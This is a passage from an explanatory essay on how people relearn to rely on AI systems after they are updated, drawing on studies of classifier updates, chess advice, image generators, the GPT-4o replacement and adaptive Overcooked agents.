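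The payoffs made this result likely. A worker who knows the boundary perfectly earns 3.2 cents per object when Marvin is right 80 per cent of the time, and 3.4 cents at 85 per cent. Over the remaining 75 objects, the better version is worth at most 15 cents more, and accepting a single wrong answer costs 16. Even a worker who relearned the boundary after one mistake would have earned slightly less than without the update. With a longer game or a smaller penalty for mistakes, the incompatible update could have increased earnings.

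The researchers also tested whether real classifiers trained on more data still get right the cases that earlier versions got right. They trained one version on 200 examples and another on 5,000 to predict reoffending, unpaid loans or deaths in hospital. Compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, so the new versions failed on about 24% to 60% of the cases the old ones had got right.

These figures may overstate the problem for ordinary updates, since few updates use 25 times as much data. The researchers also measured improvement by how well the classifiers ranked cases, not by how often they were right. With a score of 0.40, a new classifier can be right more often than the old one only if the old one was right less than 62.5 per cent of the time.

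### How long does relearning take?

Scores in Marvin's game settled again before the end, so people needed fewer than 75 objects to relearn. Hatherley (2025) warns in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that the relearning period could be dangerous in medicine, where users may be making decisions about patients before they catch up.

People had less time to adjust in a chess experiment that Liu (2026) reanalysed in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*. The study had 100 participants and 30 trials. In each trial, people chose a move, saw an AI's advice and then made a final choice. For one group, the accuracy of the advice fell from 80 to 20 per cent after trial 20.

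| Trials | Final choices that were right |
|---|---|
| 11 to 20, good advice | 70% |
| 21 to 25, bad advice | 21% |
| 26 to 30, bad advice | 33% |

In the first five trials after the change, people did about as well as if they had accepted every recommendation. They improved a little in the next five, but only about 8 per cent of the people Liu analysed individually got back to 90 per cent of their earlier score. Their first choices, made before they saw the advice, showed no comparable drop, so the decline came from the advice rather than from their own chess.

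However, requiring people to return to their earlier score is too strict a test of relearning. They had reached that score with help from a good adviser, and someone who correctly ignored the bad adviser would still have lost that help. Comparing people's first and final choices in each trial would better show whether they had learned to ignore the advice.

Long experience can also slow relearning. Suppose a user has seen an AI get 80 of 100 answers right, and its accuracy then falls to 20 per cent. If they give every result equal weight, it takes about 100 more results for their estimate of its accuracy to fall to 50 per cent, since (80 + 20) / 200 = 0.5. A user who had seen only ten answers, eight of them right, would reach 50 per cent after about ten more.

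Someone who gives more weight to recent results will adjust sooner, as many of the students in Strickland's ship-classification study did. A user who realises that the AI has changed can disregard the old results altogether.

### How can people tell that an agent has changed?

An unexpected error is one clue that the agent has changed, but it may take a while to appear. In the worked example, the new model gets 90 per cent of the trusted cases right, so the chance that a user sees no error in the first ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. An error is a strong clue here because the old model never failed on those cases. It would be a much weaker clue if the old model had always failed at random on one case in ten.

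Users can notice that a system has changed, even without feedback on its accuracy, if it answers the same question differently. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters identical details for two patients, one before an update and one after it, and gets two different diagnoses. The doctor can't tell why the system changed or which diagnosis is right. Hatherley calls this difficulty "update opacity". It can also arise between hospitals if each updates its own copy of a system with local data, so a doctor who learned the system's habits at one hospital might be wrong about the copy at another.

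Without feedback or such a clue, people may not notice a fall in accuracy. In a second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students talked to AI assistants with different track records but never saw the correct answers. Their confidence moved towards the assistant's position by an average of 46, 43 and 45 percentage points in the three conditions, so the assistant's record made almost no difference. In the first experiment, students got feedback, and their reliance came to reflect the assistant's record. The experiments did not include an update, but students who cannot tell a good assistant from a poor one will probably also miss a decline in a good one.

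Even when people know about an update, they may misjudge its effect. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected the moves of an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds of corrections, the program offered an updated agent. Most participants watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

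When the update was harmful overall, people who watched both agents on the board they had just corrected chose correctly only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for people who watched them on a board with the largest difference in score.

Solomon and colleagues conclude that people tend to assume their feedback has helped. But people may have kept some harmful updates because they saw the agent improve on one board, even though its average score across the 18 boards used for scoring fell. That improvement was a good reason to keep an update. Expecting improvement was also reasonable, since 65 per cent of updates raised the agent's average score in the group that received every update automatically.

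### New versions of language models

Many chatbot users have been through such a change. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT, and people campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o to keep the older model.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 13 per cent expressed practical dependence, such as relying on a way of working built around the model, and about 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment. Some users felt they had lost a collaborator they knew how to work with. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) concludes that the value people build up through long use of a model does not automatically carry over to its successor.

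These posts come from people who cared enough to write, so the percentages don't describe ChatGPT users in general. They also don't measure whether people became worse at predicting the model's answers.

Users may notice a real change but describe it wrongly. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested many users' claim that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. They ran 14 scripted conversations about emotional problems five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and had a language model score the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

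| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.7 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.4 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.7 | 9.4 | 9.3 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but those in the other two measures were. Keeman and Keeman suggest that users felt these changes and called them a loss of empathy. This is possible, but the study included no users. The automated judge might also have missed differences in warmth that people would feel, and GPT-5-mini is smaller than GPT-5, the model many users were complaining about.

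Users also notice other signs that a model may have changed. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about model releases, paraphrases one person who noticed that tasks that normally took a minute were returning nonsense in ten seconds. Another complained that the service ignored their choice of model. If a service does switch models without telling users, their picture of the agent may combine the habits of several models and predict none of them well.

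An experiment with image generators gives better evidence about how people adjust to a newer model. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture by writing at least ten prompts within 25 minutes. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote the person's prompts, without telling them which one.

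People using DALL-E 3 made closer copies than people using DALL-E 2. To find out why, the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. This reproduced 51 per cent of the improvement. The other 49 per cent came from people writing different prompts for the newer model, which they learned to do by trial and error.

Unlike in the incompatible version of Marvin's game, old habits therefore worked better on the new model than on the old one, but they produced only half the possible gain. But nobody in the experiment switched models, and someone with years of practice on the older model might take longer to change their prompts than a new user would, just as people carry beliefs about an AI from one task to the next.

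None of these studies had the same people predict a model's answers before and after an update. Researchers could have regular users predict which of their own tasks a model will get right, then repeat the test just after a new version arrives and again some weeks later.

### Agents that change during play

Some agents, such as the NestRL agent and the Coordination Transformer introduced in *CooT*, can change their behaviour between rounds without changing their policy. The Coordination Transformer chooses its moves using a record of its last five episodes, so a habit the player notices in the second round may be gone by the fifth.

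In the human study, 36 people each played 32 rounds of Overcooked in the Coordination Ring kitchen. They played a block of eight rounds with each of four agents, in randomised order, and each block took just over five minutes. Two of the other agents, MEP and HSP, had trained with varied partners, and the third was a simple imitation agent with no memory.

| | Average score | Rating for adaptivity | People who preferred it | Comments that mentioned adaptation |
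|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Transformer | 63.5 | 3.1 | 18 | 9 |
| MEP | 53.0 | 2.9 | 8 | 4 |
| Imitation agent | 51.0 | 1.8 | 5 | 3 |
| HSP | 40.5 | 2.2 | 5 | 5 |

People scored about half a soup more per round with the Coordination Transformer than with MEP. This doesn't show that they learned, because an agent that was better from the first round would also produce a higher average.

Simulations suggest that the agent can improve even when its partner doesn't learn. With artificial partners in the same kitchen, it averaged about 30 points in the first episode and 42 over the next four. But its overall average with artificial partners was about the same as MEP's and HSP's, so its ability to adapt may not fully explain why it did better than they did when paired with people. People may also have found it easier to learn.

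Players' impressions are weak evidence about which partner was learning. Three people said the imitation agent had adapted, although it could not. One wrote, "He acts stupid at first but learns very fast." Another thought it had improved and then got worse. The players themselves may have changed, or the game may have gone differently from round to round.

More people credited the Coordination Transformer with adapting than credited the imitation agent, but the difference could be due to chance. Eight people credited only the Transformer, and two credited only the imitation agent. If each of these ten people had been equally likely to credit either agent, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in nine.

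As with the NestRL agent, erasing the agent's memory would help separate the two kinds of learning. Researchers could erase it after every round for some players, and give half of those players an unfamiliar agent of equal strength in the last round. The scores below are invented.

| | Round 1 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps its record | 45 | 75 |
| Researchers erase the record after every round | 45 | 60 |
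| The same, but with an unfamiliar agent in round 8 | 45 | 52 |

Of the 30 points the first group gained, 15 would depend on the agent's record, 8 would come from the person's knowledge of this agent, and 7 would come from general skill.

This division assumes that people learn as much about an agent that keeps changing as about one that starts afresh each time. If they learn less, which is possible, the record would account for more than 15 points. To check, researchers could erase the record just before round 8 for half of the first group. If those players scored 55 while players accustomed to the memoryless version scored 60, then probably either the changing agent had been harder to learn or the players had come to expect help that it no longer gave.
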